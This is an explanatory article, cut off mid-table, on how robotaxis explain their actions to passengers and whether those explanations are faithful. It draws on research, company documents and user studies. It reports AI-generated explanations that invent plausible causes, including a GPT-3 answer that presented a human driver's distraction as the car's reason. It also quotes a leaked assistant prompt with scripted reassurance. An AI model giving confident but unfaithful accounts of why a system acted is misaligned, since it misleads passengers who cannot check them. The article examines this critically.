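# How autonomous vehicles explain their decisions to passengers, and how to tell whether the explanations are accurate

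## What a car's explanation can be right or wrong about

An autonomous vehicle has software that can do all the driving without a person steering or supervising. Some already carry the public as driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, has driven more than 200 million miles this way, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

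A robotaxi passenger has no driver to ask when the car brakes or changes lane. Developers can instead provide explanations as on-screen text, spoken messages, or sentences that an AI model writes about the scene. Passengers can check an explanation against the view from the window, but not against what the software detected or what made the car act. A sensible explanation can therefore hide that the software has misread a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic light.

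Suppose a robotaxi brakes while its screen shows "Slowing for a cyclist". Whether that message is accurate depends mostly on what happened in the software before the brakes engaged.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Engineers have traditionally split driving software into four parts, which *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists as perception, prediction, planning and control. Each part works on the output of the one before it.

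Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and signals. Each object has a position, a motion and a class, such as cyclist, pedestrian or vehicle. The perception record is the log of what the vehicle detected, when it did so and how it classified each thing. In the example, an entry might show a cyclist 25 metres ahead, close to the kerb, moving at 15 km/h.

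Prediction estimates where each object will go next. The object's class matters because a bicycle can swerve around an opening car door in a way a van cannot. Waymo says in its public description of its software that it forecasts many possible paths for each road user and treats cars, cyclists and pedestrians as moving differently. The planner then chooses a path and speed to suit those forecasts, in this case a lower speed until there is room to pass. Control converts the choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

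In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of newer designs, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how the later stages of this sequence amplify mistakes that begin in perception. One such mistake is misclassification, or giving a detected object or signal the wrong class. If perception tracks the cyclist as a vehicle, prediction forecasts a vehicle's path and the planner leaves the room a vehicle would need.

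Newer systems merge some or all of these parts. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single model that takes in camera images, can write text about the scene and outputs a driving path. Hu and colleagues write the general design as

$$a_t = H(F(x))$$

Here $x$ is the model's input at time $t$, which consists of camera images, the car's speed and steering, and possibly an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". $F$ is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and $H$ is the component that converts the output of $F$ into an action, $a_t$.

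NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), for example, works through a fixed sequence of camera images, the car's recent motion, reasoning text and path, with each item conditioned on all the earlier ones. Reasoning text is what a VLA writes about the scene and its intended manoeuvre before it outputs a path. The path consists of 64 points at tenth-of-a-second intervals, roughly six seconds of driving, and each point has a position and a heading. Such a model might write that it will slow for the cyclist ahead and then output a path that slows. This order shows that the text was available when the model computed the path, but not that the text caused the path. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out how much the path depends on the words.

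Merging the parts also removes labels that would help someone check an explanation. A modular system stores labels such as "cyclist" or "vehicle", which an engineer can look up. A VLA can go from images to a path through large arrays of numbers without storing such a label anywhere.

Some working fleets fall between these extremes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that train together and exchange learned numerical representations, but also output explicit objects and attributes that the system can check as it drives. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so it uses one to provide "hints" about unusual scenes. A separate validation layer checks every path the main system proposes. Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, which maps sensor readings to driving without separate hand-built stages.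 However, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is exaggerated.

### Three claims and four cases

"Slowing for a cyclist" contains three claims:

- about the scene: there is a cyclist on the road;
- about detection: the software detected something there and classed it as a cyclist;
- about the cause: that detection is why the car slowed.

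Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the sentence "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down" as a "double promise" that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. It helps to treat detection as a separate claim, because a message can name a cyclist who is on the road even though the software tracked that cyclist as something else.

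Four cases cover the main possibilities. The message on the screen is the same in all of them.

| Case | On the road | In the software | Cause of the slowing | What a passenger notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A cyclist | A cyclist | The cyclist | Nothing wrong |
| B | A cyclist | A cyclist | Something else | Nothing wrong |
| C | A cyclist | A vehicle or an unknown object | The object, under the wrong class | Nothing wrong |
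| D | No cyclist | A cyclist | The phantom cyclist | An empty road |

Case A is what a passenger naturally assumes.

Case B can easily occur because cars slow for many reasons that a passenger cannot observe. For example, Waymo (2021) describes a car slowing for a blind curve on a narrow road because its sensors cannot detect what is around the bend. The company's vehicles also have independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop the car when the primary system fails to respond. If the car slows for one of these reasons while a cyclist is riding ahead, the message names the wrong cause but still looks right to the passenger.

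*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes tests that the autonomous-vehicle company Motional ran with MIT researchers on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. During the tests, the car detected a cyclist and stopped. A display of the factors behind the planner's decisions showed that the experimental planner was not basing its driving on the cyclist at all, and later analysis found that a safety backup had braked. The explanation "Stopping for a cyclist" would have been correct about the scene and about detection, and might have been loosely correct about the cause if the backup was reacting to the cyclist. But it would have been false about the planner, which normally decides how to follow or pass a cyclist.

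The word "cyclist" in Case C must have come from a source with its own access to the scene, such as a language model that describes the camera images correctly while a different part of the system drives. If the message had simply repeated the class in the perception record, the screen would have shown "Slowing for a vehicle" and the passenger could have spotted the mismatch. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driving models, identifies a similar risk: text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. The slowing in Case C may be suitable at that moment, but trouble could come a second or two later if the cyclist moves in a way that the software does not predict for a vehicle.

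In Motional's tests, a car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed that the cone was the reason. That explanation seemed reasonable until researchers ran a simple counterfactual test, which means changing one thing and observing what else changes. They removed the cone, and the car stopped there anyway. According to the display, the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle. This resembles Case D, although the phantom here was a vehicle and Tomov places the fault in the planner rather than in detection. In both cases, a passenger would have experienced the car stopping for something that was not there.

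Cases A, B and C look identical to a passenger. In each case there is a cyclist, the car slows, and the message fits. The message conflicts with what is on the street only in Case D.

Even that check has limits, because a passenger who looks up and sees no cyclist may have a worse view than the car. Waymo's sensors cover the full circle around the car, work in the dark, and can detect some objects hundreds of metres away. The company also says its software keeps track of a car that has disappeared behind a truck. An empty street is good evidence of a phantom only if the passenger can clearly see the whole relevant stretch.

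### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it is true of the system. For this distinction they usually cite *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language-processing models. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier work, criticized researchers for conflating them, and argued for evaluating the two properties separately.

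An explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing, given what that person can see and knows. It is faithful if it correctly reports what the system represented and what caused the system's action. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful.

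Under these definitions, the message in Case A is both plausible and faithful. In Cases B and C it is plausible but unfaithful, because it misreports the cause in B and the class in C. In Case D the message is faithful even though the detection was faulty, because the software did represent a cyclist and that representation did slow the car. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that a method of explanation should work on a model's incorrect outputs just as it does on its correct ones.

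Checking an explanation by eye is therefore almost useless for telling whether it is faithful. Passengers would reject the faithful message in Case D and accept the unfaithful ones in Cases B and C. A company that relied on passengers to report bad explanations would hear about phantom cyclists but very little about misclassified cyclists.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness is a post-hoc explanation, which is generated after or alongside the decision by a process that did not make it. They describe an extra text generator that learns from written explanations. Its training rewards text that resembles a good explanation but does not tie that text to the model's actual decision process. They are also sceptical of claims that a system is interpretable by design, which they think still need to be verified. The same caution should apply to a VLA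 that writes its reasons before it outputs a path.

They rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out using evidence that explanations help people perform better. They imagine a system that highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust it, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. A driving equivalent would be a display whose messages became vague whenever the car's perception was working poorly. Passengers might learn to read the vagueness as a warning, which would be useful to them even if none of the messages were faithful.

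Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the software computed, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. They suggest assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs. "Slowing for a cyclist" can be faithful enough for a passenger even if it omits the cyclist's speed, the wet road and the bus behind, but not if the cyclist wasn't the reason the car slowed. The degree is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

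### Passengers, safety drivers and engineers

The same message can be harmless to one reader and risky for another, depending on what else they can look at and do. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone relies on it for a serious decision. They give the example of a judge reading a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

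An engineer is the best placed of the three to work out why the car acted as it did, because the message is only one of several pieces of evidence available to them. In Case C, an engineer with access to the perception record can see that the software tracked the cyclist as a vehicle, and can replay the scene without the cyclist to see whether the car still slows.

A safety driver, the trained person at the wheel of a test vehicle, may have no time to read logs but can take over. Under California's rules for autonomous vehicles, in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, this person is expected to monitor the road, supervise the system, and be able to take physical control at any time. Accurate information is very useful to someone in that role. After noticing that the planner was not acting on the cyclist, the Motional safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist, and the later finding about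 the backup system showed that the caution was justified.

The same rules define a passenger as an occupant with "no role in the operation of that vehicle" while the autonomous technology is engaged. A passenger may summon the car and enter a destination, but does not monitor the car. The definition of the driving task explicitly includes detecting and classifying objects, so the law does not make passengers responsible for checking whether the car has recognised a cyclist. In practice, they also have few ways to check.

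A passenger who suspects that an explanation is wrong can do little about it. According to Waymo's help page *In-car features*, riders can press one button to contact support and another, "Pull over", to end the ride early, after which the car looks for a safe place to stop. Everything else except the screens and the seat and window controls is "off-limits". *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2025), a review of research on explanations in vehicles, concludes that when people feel they have no control, how safe they feel depends mainly on trust. A plausible message can raise that trust whether or not it is faithful.

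Help can be slow to arrive even when a passenger notices a problem. Motor1 reported that a Waymo rider named Crawford phoned support to say that the car was travelling on the wrong side of the road. By his account, it took more than five minutes to reach someone who could actively help. A passenger in Case B or Case C would not see that anything was wrong, and so would have no reason to call.

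## What explanations vehicles give and how each kind is produced

A vehicle can produce the message "Slowing for a cyclist" in several ways. It may display a stock message written by an engineer, run a small program that assembles the sentence from the perception record, or use a language model to compose it from a camera image. These methods use different data and fail in different ways, so anyone judging an explanation should first find out which method produced it and what data that method had access to.

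### Drawings of detected objects

Waymo's passengers get much of their explanation from a live picture of the road. Waymo (2019) describes it as a simplified view of what the sensors are picking up, which stays on the screen throughout the ride. Ryan Powell, who led user-experience research at Waymo, describes an early version in Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars*. A green line marked the car's path, and flat blue rectangles stood for other vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists appeared as the lidar's laser points, because riders liked to see people's arms and legs move. Pedestrians had a white underline and cyclists a blue one.

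That code means the drawing could reveal a classification error. If the software tracked a cyclist as a vehicle, and the screen took its classes from the perception record, a blue rectangle would appear where the passenger could see a bicycle. A passenger who knew the code and looked up at the right moment could then notice Case C.

Waymo's designers first tried drawing nearby traffic with laser points too, but the points come only from surfaces that face the car, so vehicles looked half finished, "almost like an error". The team worried that this would make riders doubt the technology, so it switched to rectangles. The rectangles may be just as accurate, since driving software often tracks a vehicle as a box, but designers who remove whatever looks like an error could also remove signs of a real one.

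In some designs, such as modular systems, the screen can draw the same objects the planner uses. Woven by Toyota's *Deploying a Machine-Learned Planner for Autonomous Vehicles in San Francisco* describes a planner that takes the output of perception and a map, then computes a path with a single neural network. A layer of rules after the network guarantees certain behaviour, such as stopping a minimum distance from a red light. A screen that drew the same perception output would show the objects this planner received, but not which object changed the path or whether a rule had overruled the network. In Motional's tests, such a drawing would have included the cyclist, because the software had detected one, even though the planner was not acting on it.

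In the manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, which covers a system that requires an attentive driver, Tesla warns that the visualization "may not be a holistic representation" of what the software takes into account. Tesla also describes highlighted objects as priorities that the system is "actively controlling for". This is a claim that those objects affect how the car drives, but the manual does not explain how the software chooses which objects to highlight.

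The conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with that claim. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, said that one neural network takes in video and outputs the car's next action, with no explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries in between. Engineers can prompt the same network to output objects, traffic lights and road edges, but Elluswamy called everything except the control actions "auxiliary". On this account, a cyclist drawn on the car's screen and a braking command are two outputs of one network. The drawing is some evidence that the network registered a cyclist, but the braking command is not computed from the drawn object.

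Drawings can also omit or misrepresent what the car detects. According to *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, a guide to the 2022 software on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, the drawings did not match the car's detections one to one, and objects the software could not identify appeared as a pile of debris whatever their shape. The software may therefore have detected a cyclist who is missing from the screen.

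Omeiza (2022), in the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, points out that existing displays may show the perceived scene and the planned path but don't answer "why", "why not" or "what if" questions. Passengers therefore have to infer the reasons for the car's actions themselves.

### Fixed status messages

Waymo adds text to the picture on its screen, in what it calls a status layer. When the car has stopped for longer than usual, the screen may read "yielding to pedestrians", which the company presents as both what the car is doing and why. Powell lists other messages about traffic signals, stop signs, railway crossings and school zones. The car adds a sound when, for example, it brakes suddenly for something the passenger cannot see, which is also when the passenger is least able to check the message.

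People write such messages in advance, and the software shows one when certain conditions are met. The message's accuracy depends on those conditions, which neither of Waymo's accounts describes. The planner might report that a pedestrian's predicted path is keeping the car stationary, in which case the message is faithful. Alternatively, a display program might show the message whenever the car has stopped and a pedestrian is nearby. The passenger would read the same words, but in the second design they would be a guess, and they would be wrong whenever the car was actually waiting for something else, such as a reversing van.

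A short list of messages also leaves out reasons for stopping that its designers didn't think of. When a car stops for one of those reasons, the software must show the closest message or none at all.

However, a short list of messages is much easier to audit than free text. An engineer can read the code that triggers each message and replay logged stops to see whether the trigger matched the planner's reason. A language model can write too many different sentences for anyone to check them all this way.

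Some cues concern the route rather than the next few seconds of driving. Waymo describes a ride in Phoenix during which audio cues told David Waechter, the executive director of 3 Feet Please, that the car was taking another route to avoid cyclists. Such a cue could be faithful if the routing software recorded the reason for the detour, but it would not be evidence that the car had correctly classified any particular cyclist beside it.

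### Sentences built from driving data

A program can also write a new sentence for each event by filling in a template such as "[action] for [object] [position]". It takes the action from the planner's output, and the object and its position from the perception record. If the target speed is falling and a cyclist is 25 metres ahead, the program produces "Slowing for cyclist ahead".

The sentence can be wrong even when both pieces of data are correct, because the rule that connects them can be wrong. For example, a designer might program the system to name the nearest object in the car's lane. That rule will often be right, but if the planner slowed for a red light beyond the cyclist, the sentence will still name the cyclist (Case B). Errors in an object's class are easier to notice, because the sentence repeats whatever class is in the perception record.

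Omeiza's thesis describes explainers that learn from data how driving scenes relate to the vehicle's actions. They use the vehicle's actions, its observations and the rules of the road. A tree-based model, which reaches its output through a branching series of tests, learns to predict the action from annotated driving scenes. The explainer then estimates how much each feature of the scene contributed to that prediction and turns the important ones into a sentence. It can also generate a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have led to a different action.

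The tree-based model predicted one of four actions: stopping, moving, changing lane to the left, or changing lane to the right. It was correct in 75% of test cases and was more accurate for stopping and moving than for lane changes. In the other 25%, it predicted an action that the vehicle did not take, so the features behind the prediction could hardly explain what the vehicle did.

Omeiza also reports how certain the explainer was, using entropy:

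$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to action $i$. $H$ is 0 when one action has all the probability, 1 when two actions split it evenly, and 2 when all four are equally likely. The scores ranged from 0 to 1.46 with a median of 0.95, so about half of the explanations were based on predictions roughly as uncertain as an even split between two actions, or more uncertain.

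An explainer can predict a vehicle's action confidently and correctly but still give the wrong reason for it. For example, if a car brakes for a red light while a cyclist rides ahead, a decision tree that has learned to associate cyclists with braking will predict the braking correctly but name the cyclist as the reason.

Omeiza assessed the sentences with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much the wording overlaps with reference sentences, and with ratings from participants. Both methods help show whether an explanation reads well. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, they measure plausibility, and a sentence that names the wrong cause in natural English can score well on both.

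According to the thesis, explainers should be transparent so that auditors can examine them. Decision trees allow this, because an auditor can follow the branches to see why the explainer chose its words. But the branches reveal nothing new about the planner. CW-Net, the method behind Motional's display, tries to provide that information by tying its labels to the planner's own computation.

### Captions and answers from language models

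A vision-language model can write about a camera image without reading anything from the driving software. If it is shown a cyclist ahead and told that the car is slowing, it will probably write that the car is slowing for the cyclist, because that is the usual explanation in its training data. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such explanations "declarative" because they are not grounded in the driving system's intermediate outputs, and calls explanations that are grounded in those outputs "aligned".

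When a declarative caption is wrong, it typically pairs a correct description with an invented cause. Fluent wording makes the error worse because the sentence will usually match what is on the street, as in Case C.

The caption model can help engineers find errors because it interprets the scene independently and may not make the same mistakes as the car's perception system. If the caption describes a cyclist but the perception record lists a vehicle, at least one of them is wrong, and the engineer knows which detection to check. A passenger sees only the caption, and may become more confident in a car that has misinterpreted the scene.

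In some cars, a language model influences the driving. KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla* describes an earlier design from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, in which an end-to-end driving model called System 1 worked with a vision-language model called System 2. Waymo divides the work similarly when it uses "hints" about unusual scenes. Text from the language model might describe something that really influenced the car. But a different model computes the path, and its output can depart from the language model's advice or slow the car for a different reason.

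Tesla's approach removes that division. Elluswamy said that engineers can query the driving network itself, in plain language, about why it made a decision. The answer can draw on the network's internal representations, which an outside caption model cannot access. But the answer is still a separate output from the driving decision, with the weakness Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out in post-hoc text generators, so it needs testing as much as any other explanation.

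### Reasoning text written before the path

The case for treating a vehicle's stated reasons as its actual reasons is strongest when a vision-language-action (VLA) model writes them before it generates the path, because the same model produces both the reasons and the path.

Calling a system a vision-language-action (VLA) model does not guarantee that it writes its explanation before choosing an action. *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) describes VLA designs ranging from "explanatory overlays" to "reasoning-centric agents". The text in an overlay may have no effect on the driving, so a buyer or regulator should ask when the model writes it.

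Developers sometimes claim more than the order of a model's outputs can support. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) promotes Alpamayo 1.5, which outputs both a path and text, as "establishing causal reasoning that improves safety auditing". But the text might read "slow for the cyclist" while the path keeps the car at the same speed, or the two might agree only because the model inferred both from the images. The text may also describe the scene incorrectly, for example by placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

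The form of the text matters too. Within their survey of 130 driving methods, Tang and colleagues distinguish four types of reasoning in language:

- Descriptive reasoning names the important objects and risks, and gives a reason for the manoeuvre.
- Procedural reasoning follows set stages, often perception, prediction and planning. A fixed template can say too much about an empty road and too little about a complicated merge.
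- Reflective reasoning includes a critique and revision of the model's first attempt, so a display that showed only the first attempt could give a reason the model had since dropped.
- Compressed reasoning shortens the text, or uses it in training and then leaves some or all of it out when the car drives.

If a vision-language-action (VLA) model compresses its reasoning and drives without writing anything, there is no reasoning text to show passengers. Any explanation on the screen must then come from another process or from an extra request to the model.

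Developers have good reason to compress a model's written reasoning, because writing it out slows the car's response. One system in the survey, OneVL, replaces the text with six internal positions, four visual and two linguistic. It took 4.46 seconds on a planning benchmark, against 6.58 seconds for a version that wrote its reasoning out, and it scored slightly higher (88.84 against 88.29). At 50 km/h, a car covers about 29 metres in the 2.1 seconds saved. Another system, AdaThinkDrive, writes out its reasoning only some of the time. Elluswamy said Tesla's network can likewise reason at length when a situation needs it, but would respond too slowly if it always did so. A passenger in a car that switches like this would get reasoning text for only some manoeuvres.

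### What passengers get now

The three American robotaxi companies, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, differ considerably in what they describe showing passengers, but none describes showing them reasoning text.

Waymo offers the most. Besides the drawing and status messages, it has added Google's Gemini, a conversational AI model, to its purpose-built Ojai vehicles. Waymo announced the feature in July 2026, and Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) confirmed in August that it was in the cars. Riders press a button to ask Gemini to cool the cabin, find a nearby coffee shop or give them information about their journey.

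Passengers may ask Waymo's Gemini assistant why the car braked, but it has no means of knowing. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* states that Gemini "operates independently from the Waymo Driver", the company's name for its driving system, and "does not have access to real-time driving data". Any reason it gave for a particular stop would therefore be a guess. Gemini can pass on a spoken request to pull over but has no other control over the car's movement or route.

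An earlier set of instructions for the assistant deals with this problem by forbidding such answers. The best source is Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, which reproduces large parts of the instructions, a document of more than 1,200 lines that Wong found in the code of Waymo's app. *Waymo robotaxis may get Gemini AI in-car assistant* (Gülen, 2025) dates the discovery to late December 2025.

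Under these instructions, the assistant must never "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" the car's real-time actions. If a rider questions a manoeuvre, it has to say that it cannot analyse specific driving events, then make a general statement about safety. Complaints go to the feedback form in the app. The assistant's listed functions cover lights, music, temperature, the fan, the car's location and calls to rider support. None of them reads the perception record or the planner.

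An assistant with no driving data is right to refuse to explain the car's decisions, but its scripted reassurance is harder to defend. When a nervous rider says "That seems close", the sample reply is that the Waymo Driver "sees all around the vehicle" and is built to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. The assistant would say this whether or not the car had detected the object that worried the rider, so the reply gives the rider no information about that moment.

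The instructions were for an unreleased version, and a Waymo spokesperson said at the time that the features its team was testing might not reach riders. The released assistant may therefore follow different rules. Waymo's July statement is better evidence of what data the assistant can read.

The Ojai's redesigned screens can also show less than before. A rider can choose Calm Mode, which dims the screen and shows very little trip information. When only one person is on board, the unused screens may show only trip status or media.

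Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, puts a touchscreen beside each of the four seats in its cars. According to Zoox (2025), riders can check their arrival time, location and route. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) does not mention any on-screen reason for the car's behaviour. In the manual, Zoox asks riders to stay seated after an unexpected stop and wait for the car to move or for support staff to contact them, although on another page it asks them to contact support immediately. Either way, any explanation would have to come from a person, and its accuracy would depend on what data that person could see.

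Tesla gives its robotaxi riders less explanation than it gives its drivers. The manual for its supervised system, whose driver has to be ready to take over, describes a display that highlights objects. For the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes a touchscreen with trip progress, arrival time, climate controls and entertainment. The guide doesn't mention a drawing of detected objects or reasons for manoeuvres. The rear screen in Tesla's Model Y robotaxis was similar in June 2025, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's New Camera Cleaning Feature and the Future of Cleaning Robotaxis*.

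The nearest thing to reasoning text in a production car may be Li Auto's "AI inference visualization" in China, which ASDReports' market-research page *Mind GPT* mentions. The name suggests a view of the driving software's reasoning, but it could equally refer to a drawing of detected objects and possible paths. Li Auto has since changed the underlying system. 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025) reports that the company released a VLA in August 2025 and deployed it in customers' cars. Such a model could in principle produce reasoning text from the same process that drives the car, which the older pair of models could not, but occupants may not be able to read that text.

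The data behind each kind of explanation limits what someone can infer from it.

| Kind of explanation | Data source | Can be evidence of | Cannot be evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of detected objects | Perception output, or an auxiliary output of an end-to-end network | The software represented an object, and sometimes its class | The object changed the driving, or the software missed whatever is not drawn |
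| Fixed status message | A condition chosen by engineers | The condition was met | The cause of the manoeuvre, unless the planner supplies the condition |
| Sentence from a template or learned explainer | Perception record, vehicle actions and sometimes road rules | What the record contained, and which features usually accompany an action | The planner acted on those features this time |
| Caption from a separate language model | Camera images, plus any data the developer adds | What is visible in the scene | What the driving software detected or why it acted |
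| Answer from the driving network when asked | The network's inputs and internal representations | What the network can report about the scene | The stated reason caused the action, without further tests |
| Answer from Waymo's Gemini assistant | The rider's question, general knowledge and journey information | General facts about the service or the trip | Anything about a particular manoeuvre |
| Reasoning text from a VLA | The same images and motion data as the path | What the model wrote before it computed the path | The path depended on the words, without further tests |

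## How passengers judge explanations, including wrong and vague ones

A passenger who reads "Slowing for a cyclist" cannot tell whether a template, a caption model or the driving network produced it. The passenger can only react to how convincing it seems, and most research on explanations in cars measures that reaction. Researchers play messages to people in a driving simulator or alongside a video clip, then ask how safe, anxious or trusting they feel.

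The answers show which messages people want and how they react when a message is plainly wrong. They show much less about whether explanations match how the vehicle actually made its decisions, partly because most of these experiments had no working perception system or planner for the message to describe.

### What people like when nothing is obviously wrong

People want to hear the explanation before the car acts. In *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people sat in a stationary car facing projection screens and took four simulated trips of six to eight minutes each. On each trip the car drove itself and did three unexpected things, such as changing lanes for an emergency vehicle or taking another route. On one trip it gave no explanation. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, on a third it explained each action within a second afterwards,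 and on the remaining trip it gave a reason and then asked the person to approve the action.

Participants trusted the car most when it explained itself before it acted. They trusted it more than when it gave no explanation (p = .013), gave a late explanation (p = .018) or asked for permission (p = .04), where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were none. But when the researchers averaged the early and late explanations, they found no benefit over giving no explanation (p = .48). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ reliably between the trips. Participants also thought the car that asked for permission was less intelligent than the one that announced what it would do.

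Du and colleagues point out that earlier studies fit this pattern, since those that found a gain in trust had given explanations beforehand and one that found no gain had given them afterwards. Each trip in their own experiment had different events, which may account for part of the result. The preference for earlier explanations still seems solid. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, asked 20 people, and all wanted the explanation before the manoeuvre.

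A real car often could not give seven seconds' warning. The simulator could because the researchers had scripted its actions. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 outputs a path roughly six seconds long, so a message seven seconds ahead would describe a manoeuvre not yet in that path. If a child runs into the road, the car cannot explain its response in advance. An early message is also a forecast, and the reason for slowing may change before the car slows.

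People also don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. Du and colleagues describe a 2015 simulator study by Koo and others, in which people shared the driving with the car. Messages that gave only the reason for an action produced the most positive feelings, but people drove most safely when the messages described both the action and the reason.

The kind of reason matters too. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to explain what one car did. The prompts included three kinds of explanation:

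- purpose: why the car chose these actions to reach its goal;
- mechanism: what influenced the car to act this way;
- counterfactual: what change to the scene would have made the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations on five-point scales. Explanations by purpose and by mechanism both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, respectively, on a combined quality score). The effects on trust were smaller, at about 0.04, and the range of uncertainty for purpose included zero.

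Ratings depended more on what an explanation seemed to contain than on the prompt its writer was given. The more raters thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals or intentions, the better they rated it. Whether the writer believed a person or a computer was driving made no difference to the ratings.

These ratings don't measure faithfulness, because the cars were animations and the writers guessed the cars' goals by watching them. One writer explained that a car at a crossing had acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, and raters gave this explanation an average of 4.8 out of 5. A caption model could attach the same sentence to almost any stop at a crossing without data from the planner, so a highly rated explanation can be easy to make up.

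In *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether tone changes how people feel when the information stays the same. They showed 270 people online clips of a car following another vehicle, changing lane or braking hard. Each person watched one of these situations three times, with a bare status message, a neutral explanation, and the same explanation plus soothing words. Compared with the status message, the neutral explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the soothing one lowered it by 0.34. The difference between the two explanations was too small to be reliable.

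Both kinds of explanation were also associated with higher trust than the status message. The soothing version raised positive feeling by 0.18 points over the neutral one, although it contained no more information about the road or the car. Neither style changed people's satisfaction with the explanation or their intention to use such a car. The stock reassurance in the unreleased instructions for Waymo's assistant would presumably have the same effect.

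To learn more by asking their own questions, passengers have to know what to ask. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, first invited 17 people to question what they thought was a self-driving car, while a researcher typed the replies. They asked over 300 questions. They wanted to know what had happened and what such cars can do in general, and after crashes or near-crashes they challenged the car's decisions.

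In a second experiment, 83 people watched six half-minute clips and took a quiz on what had happened in each. People who read a written explanation had a median score of 65, against 57 for those who got no explanation. Those who could only ask questions scored 58, not reliably better than those with no explanation. Only 42% of their questions were about the scene in the clip, so they missed much of what the written explanation would have told them. Similarly, passengers are unlikely to ask whether the software is tracking a cyclist as a vehicle if they have no reason to suspect it.

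The clips in fact showed human drivers, and a version of GPT-3 answered the questions using experts' notes on each clip. In a sample exchange, someone asked why the car had come so close to the vehicle in front, and the model replied that its attention had been on communication, presenting the human driver's distraction as the car's reason. Molaei and colleagues judged 95% of the model's answers about the scenes to be correct, but the answers could be correct only about the clip, because no driving software was involved. On questions that went beyond the scene, accuracy was 61% in one group and 48% in another. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from those lower figures.

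### Wrong explanations of good driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into a car's explanations to study their effects, while keeping the driving identical. They made clips of 10 to 30 seconds showing 27 simulated situations, ranging from reversing in a car park to avoiding a driver who had run a red light. The car was supposed to drive safely and legally in all of them, but the researchers later dropped three situations in which they found flaws in the driving.

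In each clip, a voice and a line of dashboard text stated what the car was doing and why. Every clip had three versions. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, they were:

- correct: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road";
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road";
- wrong action and reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

The 232 participants lived across the United States and had an average age of 23.6. Each watched all three versions of nine situations, in random order. After every clip they gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control themselves.

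| Measure | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
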